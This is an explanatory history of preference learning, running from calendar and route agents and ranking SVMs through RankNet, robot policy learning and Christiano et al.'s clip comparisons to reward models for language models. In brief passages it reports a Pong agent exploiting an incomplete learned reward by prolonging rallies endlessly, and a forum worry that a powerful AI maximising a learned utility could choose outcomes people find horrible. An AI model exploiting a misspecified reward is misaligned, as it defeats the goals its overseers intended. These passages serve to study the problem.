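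Grades also helped groups find a meeting time. Each agent predicted how its user would respond to an invitation for every free slot, and turned the predicted response into a rating. This treats the grades as cardinal, with distances between them that the developers chose rather than learned. Kozierok and Maes tested the agents on an invented group of a professor, her director and six students. They assigned each person habits and made up responses to fit them. Wrong predictions became much rarer over time. But the researchers supplied a response to every invitation, whereas real records are hard to interpret because some invitations go unanswered.

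Oh and Smith (2005), in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*, accounted for the way a full calendar distorts choices. Their agent learned which times of day a user liked by counting votes for each time slot. Refusing a free slot counted as a full vote against it, but proposing a slot counted as less than a full vote for it, because the user's favourite times might already have been taken. If the calendar was 80% full, a proposal counted as 0.2 votes. The agent reduced the weight of confirmed meetings in the same way, and also considered whether whoever called the meeting was senior to the user.

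In simulations of a four-person organisation, calendars made with the learned preferences were almost as good as those made with the true ones. The difference was below 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, at 95% confidence. The simulated users followed the negotiation rules that the agent assumed, which made their behaviour easier to interpret than that of real colleagues.

The same researchers used pairs to learn which meeting to move. When someone moved a meeting to make room for a more important one, the agent assumed that the person valued the moved meeting less than every other existing meeting. In a calendar with six meetings, one such decision gives five preference pairs. The researchers trained a general classifier, rather than a weighted sum, on these pairs.

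None of these agents treated ignored invitations as a separate category. No documented system from the period seems to have trained a ranking support vector machine on exactly accept, decline and ignore responses. Developers who used large-margin methods mostly showed several options at once and recorded which one the user picked. An option the user passed over in favour of another is easier to interpret than a single suggestion that got no answer.

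### Drivers choosing routes

In 2000, Fiechter and Rogers used support vector methods to adapt a route adviser to individual drivers. The adviser rated routes by a weighted sum of criteria that can conflict, such as time and distance, with weights that expressed how much the driver cared about each one. If a driver picks one of N routes, the choice gives N − 1 preference pairs, each ranking the chosen route above one of the others, but no information about the order of the others.

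Their experiment used 20 tasks with four routes each and produced 120 pairs per person. This is all six possible pairs from each task, which requires a complete ranking of the routes. Recording only the favourite route would have given three pairs per task, or 60 in total, so real use of the adviser would produce half as much training data per task.

The criteria are costs, so a lower total is better, and Fiechter and Rogers did not allow negative weights. This also simplifies the computation, because the sum of the weights can replace the squared length of the weight vector as a measure of its size. The task then becomes a linear program, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear.

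The restriction also prevents a serious mistake. Suppose a driver prefers a route of 30 minutes and 40 kilometres to one of 40 minutes and 30 kilometres. Without the restriction, the large-margin solution gives weights of 0.05 per minute and −0.05 per kilometre. According to these weights, every extra kilometre makes a route better, and a 60-kilometre detour that also takes 30 minutes beats the route the driver chose. If weights can't be negative, the solution is 0.1 per minute and nothing per kilometre, which fits the driver's choice equally well.

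A test on pairs of sensible routes may never expose such an error. It becomes serious when a route planner searches the whole road network for the lowest-cost route, because a negative weight lowers the cost of some detours and the planner will find them. Fiechter and Rogers could add more common-sense constraints like this to the linear program, which prevented absurd routes.

Their method predicted drivers' preferences about as accurately as a perceptron, an older algorithm that adjusts the weights in a sum each time it makes a mistake, and more accurately than a small neural network. The perceptron's similar accuracy suggests that large margins helped little on this task. The network may have done worse because it had more weights to learn and only the same 120 pairs to learn them from. A stronger reason to use the large-margin method is that constraints are easy to add to it.

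### PLIANT and PTIME

The calendar assistants from the research institute SRI International came closest to putting the ranking support vector machine into everyday office use. They were part of CALO, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to build an assistant that learns from its user. PTIME managed the calendar, and its learning component, PLIANT, learned from the schedules the user selected. According to Oh and Smith, PLIANT added each preference pair as a constraint to a quadratic optimisation problem, as Joachims had done for search results.

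PLIANT first learned when people liked to meet. It scored each schedule with a weighted sum of features, such as whether the schedule had a particular day or starting time. Showing only the highest-scoring schedules helps the user immediately, but the system then learns little about the alternatives. It may learn more by showing unusual schedules, but this wastes the user's time. PLIANT therefore used active learning, in which the program chooses the examples it learns from. Experiments in 2005 showed that it could learn preferences under various conditions, and that the balance between helping the user and learning depended on how it selected schedules.

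The weighted sum was too simple for requests that nobody could satisfy in full. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2007), in *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, give the example of Alice, who wants to meet Bob and Chris for 90 minutes on Tuesday afternoon, but they have no common free time then. Some people would shorten the meeting to an hour, and others would move it to Tuesday morning. Interviews with managers, researchers and administrative staff suggested that such decisions depend on combinations of criteria. The team chose seven criteria, including duration, location, participants and changes to existing meetings.

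To represent combinations, they used a simplified form of the Choquet integral:

F(z) = Σᵢ aᵢ zᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ aᵢⱼ min(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Here zᵢ is the degree to which a schedule satisfies criterion i. The coefficient aᵢ is the importance of criterion i on its own, and aᵢⱼ describes how criteria i and j interact. Take two criteria with a₁ = a₂ = 0.3 and a₁₂ = 0.4. A schedule that half satisfies both scores 0.5, while one that fully satisfies the first and completely fails the second scores 0.3. A weighted sum with equal weights would give both schedules the same score.

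The formula can be learned like a weighted sum by treating the 21 minimums as extra features. Together with the seven original criteria they make 28 features, and the function is linear in these, so the ranking support vector machine still applies, although the coefficients must stay within fixed limits. Adding the product x₁x₂ to learn a curved utility function works the same way.

PTIME did not have to start from nothing. A new user could sort the criteria by importance on a series of screens, from which the program calculated initial coefficients. It then combined these with the learned ones:

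F′ = α × (stated preferences) + (1 − α) × (learned preferences).

Lowering α over time gives the user's actual choices more influence. Yorke-Smith (2018) recalls in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* that PTIME typically showed ten schedules, some because they scored well and others for variety. PTIME learned by comparing the schedule the user selected with each of the others, so one choice from ten schedules gave nine preference pairs.

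Users could also reject all the schedules and change their request. Berry and colleagues note that someone might do this because none of the schedules was satisfactory, or because seeing them gave the person an idea for a better request. Rejecting them all is therefore not clear evidence that the schedules were bad.

The evaluation did not show that the learning worked for real users. In artificial tests, the learned function converged to the intended one when feedback was consistent. The tests with people had few participants and produced too little data. Users' stated preferences correlated only weakly with what the researchers took to be their true preferences, and the researchers could not show that starting from stated preferences was better than starting from random ones. Users were still satisfied, and usually found an acceptable schedule among the first three.

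That success made the learning harder to assess, because it left little room for improvement. The researchers also suspected that people took the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. If so, the nine pairs were unreliable. Someone who accepts the schedule at the top of the list may never have read the other nine, but the learner would treat it as preferred to all of them. Every such pair matches the program's existing order. Joachims's rule for clicks would give no pairs in this case.

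Later papers dealt with evaluation. *Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2009) describes how hard it was to collect enough data without a complete system in everyday use. *PTIME* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2011) reports how useful people thought the assistant was, which is a different question from whether its scoring function had improved. Yorke-Smith concludes that the project focused too much on measuring learning in controlled settings and too little on usability. He also warns that evaluating a whole system can be misleading about one of its components. In PTIME, for example, a capable scheduler could satisfy users even if the preference model was poor.

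### ARNAULD and the choice of questions

*Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization* (Gajos and Weld, 2005) introduced ARNAULD, which let a program ask for comparisons when ordinary use did not supply enough of them. Gajos and Weld built it for SUPPLE, a system that automatically designs control panels and other interfaces. SUPPLE chose the layout with the lowest weighted sum of more than 40 factors, such as the use of a slider or the shrinking of an image. Before ARNAULD, SUPPLE's developers set all the weights by hand.

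ARNAULD collected preferences in two ways. When a user changed part of an interface, for example by replacing a drop-down list with a slider, the tool recorded only that the new version was better than the one it replaced, not that it was better than every alternative. The tool could also show two versions and ask the user which was better.

Someone who replaces sliders with drop-down lists may prefer lists, or may only want to fit the controls on one screen. ARNAULD treated the change as a preference for lists, which could be wrong. But if the change affected other parts of the layout, ARNAULD also prompted the person to compare the complete old and new interfaces.

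To learn the weights, Gajos and Weld used a linear program that maximised

m − α Σᵢ ξᵢ,

where every preferred version had to cost at least m − ξᵢ less than its rival. Instead of fixing the target gap at 1, ARNAULD tried to make the shared target m as large as possible. On its own, this objective has no limit when the answers are consistent, because doubling all the weights also doubles m. A second part of the objective counteracted this by keeping the weights close to preset values, and the developer could choose how many answers those values should count for.

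The calculation took at most 0.2 seconds. A statistical method that estimated the same weights by random sampling needed about 40 seconds for accurate results, too long to make a user wait between questions.

Choosing good questions also reduced the number of answers that ARNAULD needed. With one strategy, it asked questions whose answers would rule out about half of the remaining possible weights. With another, it asked about parts of the layout where SUPPLE had used a worse control to improve the whole, or where the best two choices were nearly equal. In simulations, either strategy led to almost ideal interfaces after about 25 questions, while random questions took much longer.

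The researchers then reversed 10% of the simulated answers. The strategy based on layouts still came close to the ideal after about 25 questions, but the one based on weights did noticeably worse. It spread its questions evenly over the weights, so after a wrong answer it took too long to ask about the affected weights again. The damage from errors therefore depends on which questions come next as well as on the learning method.

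In a pilot study, four experienced programmers reached satisfactory weights in 10 to 15 minutes, while two developers who also set weights by hand needed 20 to 40 minutes. When these two later compared interfaces, their answers contradicted their hand-set weights 26% and 22% of the time. This may show that choosing between examples is easier than setting numbers, as the participants thought. Some of the contradictions could come from careless answers, and two people are too few to tell.

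### Wrong answers and changing preferences

A ranking support vector machine uses slack to tolerate pairs that don't fit, but it cannot tell which of two conflicting answers was the mistake. Belmecheri, Aribi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns*, tested how well the method handles wrong answers. The options were patterns in data, such as "people who buy X also buy Y", and the features were seven standard measures of how interesting a pattern is. A simulated user compared 20 pairs of patterns, giving the wrong answer with a fixed probability. The researchers measured the rank correlation between the learned order and the true one, where 1 means the orders are identical.

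The ranking support vector machine was stable with error rates up to 20%. At 40%, its correlation had fallen from 0.71 to 0.54, while that of the researchers' own method, AHPRank, had fallen only from 0.77 to 0.70. AHPRank calculates how well each measure alone agrees with the user's answers and gives the largest weights to the measures that agree best.

The difference probably comes less from detecting errors than from AHPRank giving every measure a positive weight. An answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries about 0.03 bits of information, so 20 such answers together carry less than a single reliable one, and AHPRank can hardly have learned much from them. But on some of the datasets, positive weights alone are enough to produce a good order. In one of them, three of the seven measures each had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the simulated user's true ranking. A standard ranking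 support vector machine can assign negative weights, so a few wrong answers may lead it to give one to a useful measure. The constraint that Fiechter and Rogers had used for routes might remove part of this disadvantage, though the test did not include it.

When data were plentiful and correct, the ranking support vector machine was instead more accurate than AHPRank. After training on 100,000 patterns from a medical dataset, its correlations were higher for all three types of simulated user, at 0.94 to 0.99 against 0.92 to 0.94. However, it took about 15 minutes, while AHPRank took roughly 10 seconds.

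Random errors are a crude model of human mistakes, since people are more likely to confuse two similar options than two very different ones. *IncVNM* (2026) builds this into a recommender that learns from sequences of clicks. Accidental clicks and nearly identical products can produce comparisons that no permitted utility function satisfies, so the method adds violation variables, which serve as slack. It also gives a comparison more weight when the current utility function puts a large gap between the two products. The weight depends only on the size of the gap, not its direction, so an accidental click on a product the user strongly dislikes would also count heavily.

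People also change their minds, so answers that were right when given can become wrong later. Belmecheri and colleagues simulated this by replacing the user's preferences after 10 of the 20 questions. The ranking support vector machine's correlation fell by 44%, while AHPRank's stayed stable. Slack doesn't help much, because half the data consistently supports the old preferences and the method gives pairs from the first and last questions the same weight. A developer can reduce the penalty on older pairs, but must then decide how quickly preferences change. Kozierok and Maes faced the same decision with their meeting agent. They recommended limiting the number of stored cases because old ones may reflect habits that have since changed, and planned to test whether gradually reducing the influence of old cases would work better than a sharp cut-off.

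## From ranking options to training behaviour, 2005 to 2017

Search engines and calendar assistants used a learned utility function to sort options that already existed. Between 2005 and 2017, researchers began to use such functions as a training goal, so that a robot or a game-playing program could try new behaviour and keep whatever raised its score. During the same years, neural networks and the logistic loss replaced linear functions and the hinge loss, starting in web search.

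### RankNet

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet, a ranking method for Microsoft's search engine. They trained on pairs of documents, as Herbrich and colleagues had done, but saw no need to learn boundaries between ranks. A search engine only has to put the results of one query in order. For two documents with a score gap of o, RankNet's loss is

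C = −P̄ × o + log(1 + exp(o)).

P̄ is the target probability that the first document should rank above the second. If P̄ is 1, the formula reduces to the logistic loss. Values between 0 and 1 represent doubt, which the hinge loss cannot represent directly. If three out of four judges prefer the first document, a developer can set P̄ to 0.75. The loss is then lowest at a score gap of about 1.1, where the Bradley-Terry model also gives a probability of 75%.

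For a tie, P̄ is 0.5 and the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero. It rises to 0.79 at a gap of 0.9, whereas two opposite hinge losses would penalise both gaps equally. In a test on artificial data, though, adding ties barely changed the share of correctly ordered pairs, which was 69.0% without them and 68.8% with them.

With a linear function, each pair of documents has a fixed difference vector. A neural network calculates its own features, which change during training, so RankNet scores both documents and calculates how sensitive each score is to a small change in each weight. Subtracting one document's sensitivities from the other's shows which weight changes would widen the gap between the scores. In a linear function, a score's sensitivity to a weight is the value of the corresponding feature, so this subtraction gives the difference vector. A neural network is more flexible,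 but training one with a hidden layer is not a convex problem and may end in a local optimum.

In one artificial test, the hidden layer helped only when there was enough training data. The true ranking function in this test was itself a network with a hidden layer. After training on 12,500 documents, a two-layer RankNet ordered 97.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 90.1% for a linear version. After training on 100 documents, both ordered about 82% correctly.

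On 17,004 real queries, Burges and colleagues measured ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the top results more weight. The two-layer network scored 0.488, the linear version 0.477 and the best competing method 0.460. The difference between the two networks was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Since even the linear version beat the best competing method, most of the improvement probably came from the loss and the training procedure. None of the competitors was a ranking support vector machine, so the test doesn't show whether the logistic loss is better than the hinge loss.

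Speed was a clearer advantage. Burges writes in *RankNet*, a Microsoft retrospective, that the company's previous system needed several days and a cluster of computers to train a ranking function, while RankNet needed a couple of hours on one machine. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes a later speedup similar to the one Joachims had found for linear functions. The program adds up what all the pairs imply for each document before updating the network, so training time grows almost in proportion to the number of documents per query instead of almost with its square.

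Burges also explains why fewer wrongly ordered pairs can mean worse search results. In one example, a relevant page drops three places from the top of the list, while another relevant page lower down rises five places. The number of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 13 to 11, but someone who reads only the first few results is worse off. RankNet's successor, LambdaRank, therefore weights each pair by how much swapping its two pages would change the measure of ranking quality.

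### Preference-based policy learning

Training a robot means finding a good policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions, rather than sorting a list of finished behaviours. This is especially hard for swarms of small robots. The goal concerns the whole swarm, so it is hard to write a reward for one robot or to demonstrate what it should do. But an expert can still watch two attempts and say which was better.

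In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, turned such judgements into a training loop:

1. The robot carries out a new policy while the expert watches.
2. The expert ranks it among the earlier ones.
3. A ranking support vector machine fits a utility function to the ranking.
4. The robot tries out variations on its own and selects one to show next.

For the third step, they used Joachims's software with a linear function and C set to 1. Choosing the features was harder. Each policy was a small neural network with 121 weights, and a tiny change in these can make a robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right. The researchers therefore described a policy by what the robot did rather than by its weights. A program grouped similar combinations of sensor and motor readings into states, and each feature was the share of time the robot spent in one state.

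Suppose there are only two states, "near a wall" and "in the open". Policy A spends 60% of its time near a wall and 40% in the open, while policy B spends 20% and 80%. If the expert prefers B, the difference vector is (−0.4, 0.4) and the solution is w = (−1.25, 1.25), which gives A a score of −0.25 and B a score of 0.75. A policy that never goes near a wall would score 1.25, higher than either policy the expert has seen. The search will therefore move towards such policies, even if the expert liked B for some other reason. The expert can then correct the mistake at the next demonstration.

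The utility function can't guide the robot into unfamiliar situations, because it gives zero weight to any state that no demonstration has reached. The researchers therefore added a bonus for visiting states that differ from those in earlier demonstrations. They also point out that a state's weight depends on which policies the expert has compared so far. For example, reaching the middle of a maze may count as a success early on but lose its value once other policies get further.

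In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a maze using infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, so all places far from the walls looked alike. Between demonstrations, it tried 70 variations and showed the expert only one. It needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the far end, compared with 140 when no learned utility function filtered the candidates before the expert judged them. This advantage depended on learning the utility function from behavioural features, since one learned from the 121 network weights did not reduce the number of demonstrations.

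The second experiment used two robots that followed the same policy and had to explore an arena while staying close together. Each robot's sensors could hardly distinguish the other robot from an obstacle. The learned function reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold.

The preference-based method was less useful on a small problem, a grid of 16 squares. It took about 30 demonstrations to find an optimal policy, while a search that looked only for behaviour unlike any already tried took about 20. But the preference-based method then kept finding more, reaching about 25 optimal policies in the first 100 demonstrations, compared with two for the novelty search.

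A fixed rule judged all of these attempts in place of a human expert, for example by preferring whichever policy came closer to the end of the maze or arrived sooner. The results show that a consistent ranking can guide a search efficiently, but not how well the method copes with a person who gets tired or makes mistakes.

### Choosing which behaviour to show

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, tried to get more out of each judgement. The expert now compared a new demonstration only with the best earlier one, which gives one preference pair at a time. To select the demonstration, the program considered both possible answers in advance. For a candidate behaviour u and the best one so far, u*, it calculated

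w⁺·u / F(w⁺) + w⁻·u* / F(w⁻).

Here w⁺ is the ranking support vector machine's solution if the expert prefers u, and w⁻ is its solution if the expert prefers u*. F is the value of the training objective, which combines the length of the weight vector with the total slack. A low value means the answer fits easily with the earlier ones, so the method treats it as more likely. The sum approximates how good the preferred behaviour will be after the expert answers, and it favours demonstrations with a real chance of beating the current best.

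The researchers tested APRIL on two standard simulations. In one, a car has to reach the top of a mountain. In the other, a program sets a cancer patient's drug dose for 12 months. A rule replaced the expert in the cancer simulation and preferred the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. The researchers compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning needed seven rounds for the car and two for the cancer treatment. APRIL matched it after 15 rounds on both tasks, without an expert demonstration.

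Akrour and colleagues conclude that a couple of dozen rankings can be enough to learn a competent policy. The tasks were small, with two inputs and one output, and the simulated expert never made a mistake. The experiments did not include the 2011 method, so they do not show how many rankings APRIL saved by choosing its demonstrations. In a separate test with artificial data, APRIL's selection method did better than random selection, but the advantage shrank as the number of features increased from 10 to 100.

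Two years later, the group gave up the ranking support vector machine to model users' mistakes. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) kept a probability distribution over many possible utility functions. They assumed that a user always answers correctly if the score gap exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, they assumed that errors become more likely as the gap shrinks, until both answers are equally likely at a gap of zero. The threshold was unknown, so the program averaged over a range of values.

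In simulations, users made more mistakes when the program underestimated their competence, because it learned more slowly and kept showing them poor attempts that were hard to tell apart. A user's error rate therefore depends partly on which attempts the program shows. The researchers also trained Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, to reach a target position such as a raised hand. This took about 10 comparisons when they described the task with 13 states, and 24 comparisons when they used 20 states.

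### Inferring human values

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser wrote a tutorial on preference learning for LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Some of the forum's members hoped that a very powerful AI could act on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. Muehlhauser suggested that methods for learning utility functions could help people think about this idea more clearly.

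He recognised that human choices are inconsistent. The methods he knew of treated inconsistencies as random deviations from a true utility function. Research on the brain, however, suggested that choices come from at least three valuation systems, only one of which resembles such a function. If that is right, adding slack or a probability of error to a model may not be enough, because there may be no single utility function for the model to recover.

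A commenter made a different objection, which would apply even to a function that fitted every recorded choice. People can only judge outcomes they can imagine, but a powerful AI would choose from all the outcomes it could bring about. If an outcome nobody had imagined scored slightly higher than the rest, the AI would choose it, however horrible people would find it. Someone replied that the function could give a low score to everything people can't imagine. That would also exclude good surprises, and the AI would still need a reliable way to recognise what people had failed to imagine.

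Fiechter and Rogers had met a harmless version of this problem in the form of absurd detours. They could rule these out because they knew in advance that longer routes are worse. The robot experiments suggest another partial remedy, which is to show people what the search has found and ask them again. This works only if people see the behaviour before it does damage and recognise what is wrong with it.

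### Learning a reward from short clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used preference learning to train much more complex behaviour, in simulated robots and in agents that played Atari games. They write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as APRIL and Programming by Feedback. They describe the earlier work as relying on hand-coded features, though APRIL had derived its features by grouping sensor readings automatically. Either way, the earlier utility function was linear, whereas Christiano and colleagues used a neural network, which for the games learned directly from the images on the screen.

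Three processes ran at the same time:

- A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to earn more predicted reward.
- The system selected pairs of clips from the resulting behaviour and sent them to a person.
- The reward model trained on the answers collected so far.

The reward model predicts a reward for each moment, and a clip's score is the sum of these rewards. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the score gap between two clips into the probability that a person will choose each one. People judge only whole clips, so the rewards for single moments have to add up to totals that explain their choices. The 2011 robot method also implicitly gave each time step a value, since a score based on shares of time is an average of such values. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can use the reward model's predictions to work out which actions to change, while the earlier method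 had to test whole policies and keep the best.

The researchers corrected the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the difference is obvious. This lowers the predicted probability from 73% to 71% for a gap of 1, and keeps it from rising above 95% however large the gap.

The allowance for random answers strongly limits the damage from a single wrong answer. If the recorded choice contradicts a score gap of 9, the hinge loss is 10 and the plain logistic loss is about 9, but with the allowance the loss cannot exceed 3.0. Once the gap is large enough, a contradicted pair has almost no further effect on the reward model.

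### Four possible answers

People judged each pair of clips with the arrow keys, choosing one clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Each answer that entered the data divided a total weight of 1 between the two clips.

| Answer | When to give it | Weight on left clip | Weight on right clip |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Left | Better things happen in the left clip | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Better things happen in the right clip | 0 | 1 |
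| Tie | Both clips look about the same | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Can't tell | The clips are confusing or hard to judge | none | none |

The loss multiplies each weight by the negative logarithm of the predicted probability for that clip. A tie therefore pulls the two totals together, as in RankNet. The researchers left "can't tell" answers out of the data. Separate keys let people show whether they were indifferent or had no judgement, whereas an ignored calendar invitation could mean either.

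Discarding pairs can still have side effects. In one task, the robot had to balance a pendulum that sometimes moved off the screen, where nobody could judge it. If people had always answered "can't tell", the data would have contained little to discourage this. The instructions were therefore to prefer a visible pendulum, as long as it had not fallen, when the other was off the screen.

Those instructions also limit what the experiments show about human preferences. For each task, the contractors received a description of good behaviour, such as moving to the right as fast as possible. Before judging a game, they had to play it for five minutes. They were judging behaviour against a goal the researchers had chosen, which is easier to do consistently than expressing their own preferences.

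### What a few thousand comparisons achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The learning program had no access to the true reward, which the researchers used to measure success. In some runs, a separate program used the true reward to answer the comparisons in place of a person.

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success later. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing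 upright.

The games needed 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. With simulated answers, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human answers usually produced similar or slightly worse results than simulated ones. In Qbert, the program trained on human answers failed to complete the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the program trained on human answers beat the standard algorithm trained on the true reward. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so the standard algorithm had little to learn from, whereas people also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

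The researchers then taught behaviour for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a program playing Enduro learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300. Comparisons made this possible because people can recognise a backflip without being able to write a formula for one. However, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results from videos.

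Each answer took three to five seconds, and people saw less than 1% of what the program did. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Human judgement was therefore no longer far more expensive than computing.

Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, considers 500 or more comparisons unrealistic for a single user and notes that the earlier methods needed far fewer. In the 2017 study, several contractors shared the work, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to adapt a program to one person. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as APRIL and Programming by Feedback, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were so short. Their tasks were also much harder.

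### Which clips to compare, and when

Part of the difference comes from how the systems chose their questions. APRIL searched for a new behaviour worth showing, while Christiano and colleagues picked clips from what the policy was already doing. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged the models' normalised predictions to get the reward. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and selected those on which the three models disagreed most.

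Choosing pairs by disagreement did not work reliably, and on some tasks random pairs led to better results. Akrour suggests that disagreement leads to too much exploration, because a reward model needn't be equally accurate everywhere to produce good behaviour. A comparison between two terrible attempts may settle a disagreement without helping the policy improve. Akrour also cites a 2024 study that did better with a single reward model and random pairs from the most recent behaviour.

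The timing of the comparisons had a clearer effect. In one experiment, the researchers collected all of them at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on endlessly. Human error was not the cause, because the answers came from the program that knew the true reward. The early comparisons had not covered the situations that the policy reached later, and the reward model had captured only part of the goal. Maximising that part led to unwanted behaviour, much as the commenter on LessWrong had feared.

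In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues therefore asked for comparisons throughout training, though less often as it went on. For the games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones had enough influence. Kozierok and Maes had recommended a similar limit for their meeting agent because users' habits change. In the Atari games the goal stayed the same, but the policy kept reaching situations that the older answers did not cover.

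## Reward models for language models and the data they learn from

The reward model that Christiano and colleagues trained for Atari games had to learn both what was happening on the screen and what people wanted, all from the same few thousand comparisons. A reward model for text starts as a language model that has already learned from huge amounts of writing, so it mainly has to learn from the comparisons which of two answers people prefer.

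### From predicting words to giving a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a long list of numbers for each one. Its last layer turns this list into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that calculates a single number. Lambert explains that the new layer usually reads the list for the answer's last token, and that this list depends on the whole prompt and answer.

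Call this list h(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer. The score is w·h(x, y) + b. If a person prefers answer y to answer z, the score gap is

w·(h(x, y) − h(x, z)).

The constant b cancels, and the expression in brackets is a difference vector. If developers train only the new layer, the features stay fixed, and learning w means classifying difference vectors. With the hinge loss and a penalty on the length of w, this would be a ranking support vector machine. With the usual logistic loss, it is logistic regression on differences, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

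Suppose the lists for two answers are (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7), and a person prefers the first. The difference vector is (0.3, −0.4). With w = (4, 2), the score gap is 0.4, which gives this choice a probability of 60%. Training the last layer can only raise the first weight and lower the second, but training the whole network can also change the lists. If the first answer's list becomes (0.9, 0.3) with w unchanged, the gap doubles to 0.8 and the probability rises to 69%.

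Developers normally train the whole network, which makes the result less predictable. OpenAI researchers who built an early reward model for summaries gave the new layer random starting weights. The outcome depended on those weights and on the order of the data, so they trained three to ten versions and kept the best. A ranking support vector machine doesn't have this problem, because it has a single best weight vector.

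Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the score difference within any pair. An answer that scores 3 may therefore be no better than one that scores 1 on another prompt. The scores in Joachims's search engine had the same limitation across queries. Choosing one zero point for the whole scale can't correct shifts that differ from prompt to prompt.

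Lambert also describes reward models that learn from single answers instead of pairs. For a maths problem, the label can be "correct" or "incorrect", and the model learns the probability that the answer is correct. In these models, a score of zero means a 50% chance that the answer is correct, much like the threshold in the classifier for accepted and declined meetings.

### Comparing summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They credit earlier work on learning to rank, including work on clicks in search results, for their approach to reward models. They had no clicks to record, so they hired people to compare pairs of summaries and collected 64,832 comparisons.

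In an earlier project at OpenAI, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore defined a good summary as one they would judge good, and trained the labellers to agree with them. The instructions asked for a summary that captured the essence of the post, was clear and accurate, served the same purpose as the post, and was short and similar in style. Qualities earlier in this list counted for more, but labellers had no fixed rule for weighing them against each other.

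Labellers first wrote what they understood from each summary without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a chat room, checked each labeller's agreement with the others and with themselves, and dismissed the weakest performers.

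Labellers agreed with each other only 72% of the time. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73%. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

Given that increase, many of the disagreements were probably mistakes, though some may still have reflected taste. If every comparison had a right answer and people made mistakes independently, 72% agreement would mean that each person was wrong about 17% of the time. A majority of three would then agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the measured figure. If the disagreements had instead come from pairs so close that everyone was guessing, a majority would have agreed with a researcher no more often than one person did.

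The researchers nevertheless collected only one judgement for most pairs, because they preferred having more pairs to having more reliable judgements. The reward model learned less from judgements that labellers were unsure about than from confident ones, but leaving out the uncertain judgements made the model worse.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. They used it to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier versions, and about 40 contractors judged the answers.

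The researchers chose these contractors by testing how well they recognised sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, and how well they answered sensitive requests in writing. In the final project, the selected contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Another group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the selection doesn't explain the level of agreement.

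The contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. They had to put helpfulness first when labelling the reward model's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

For each prompt, a contractor rated between four and nine answers and then ranked them. The researchers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality but dropped the tied pairs before training. The training set had 33,207 prompts, enough for about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, including ties.

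### Why pairs from one ranking stayed together

A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, fitting the training answers so closely that it became worse at predicting new comparisons. With shuffled pairs, one answer can change the network eight separate times, much as eight passes through the data would.

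Ouyang and colleagues solved this by treating all the pairs from one ranking as a single training example. The program scores each of the nine answers once and averages the loss over the 36 pairs before updating the network. This greatly improved accuracy on new comparisons. Averaging also keeps long rankings from dominating. Without it, a ranking of four answers, which gives only six pairs, would count a sixth as much as a ranking of nine.

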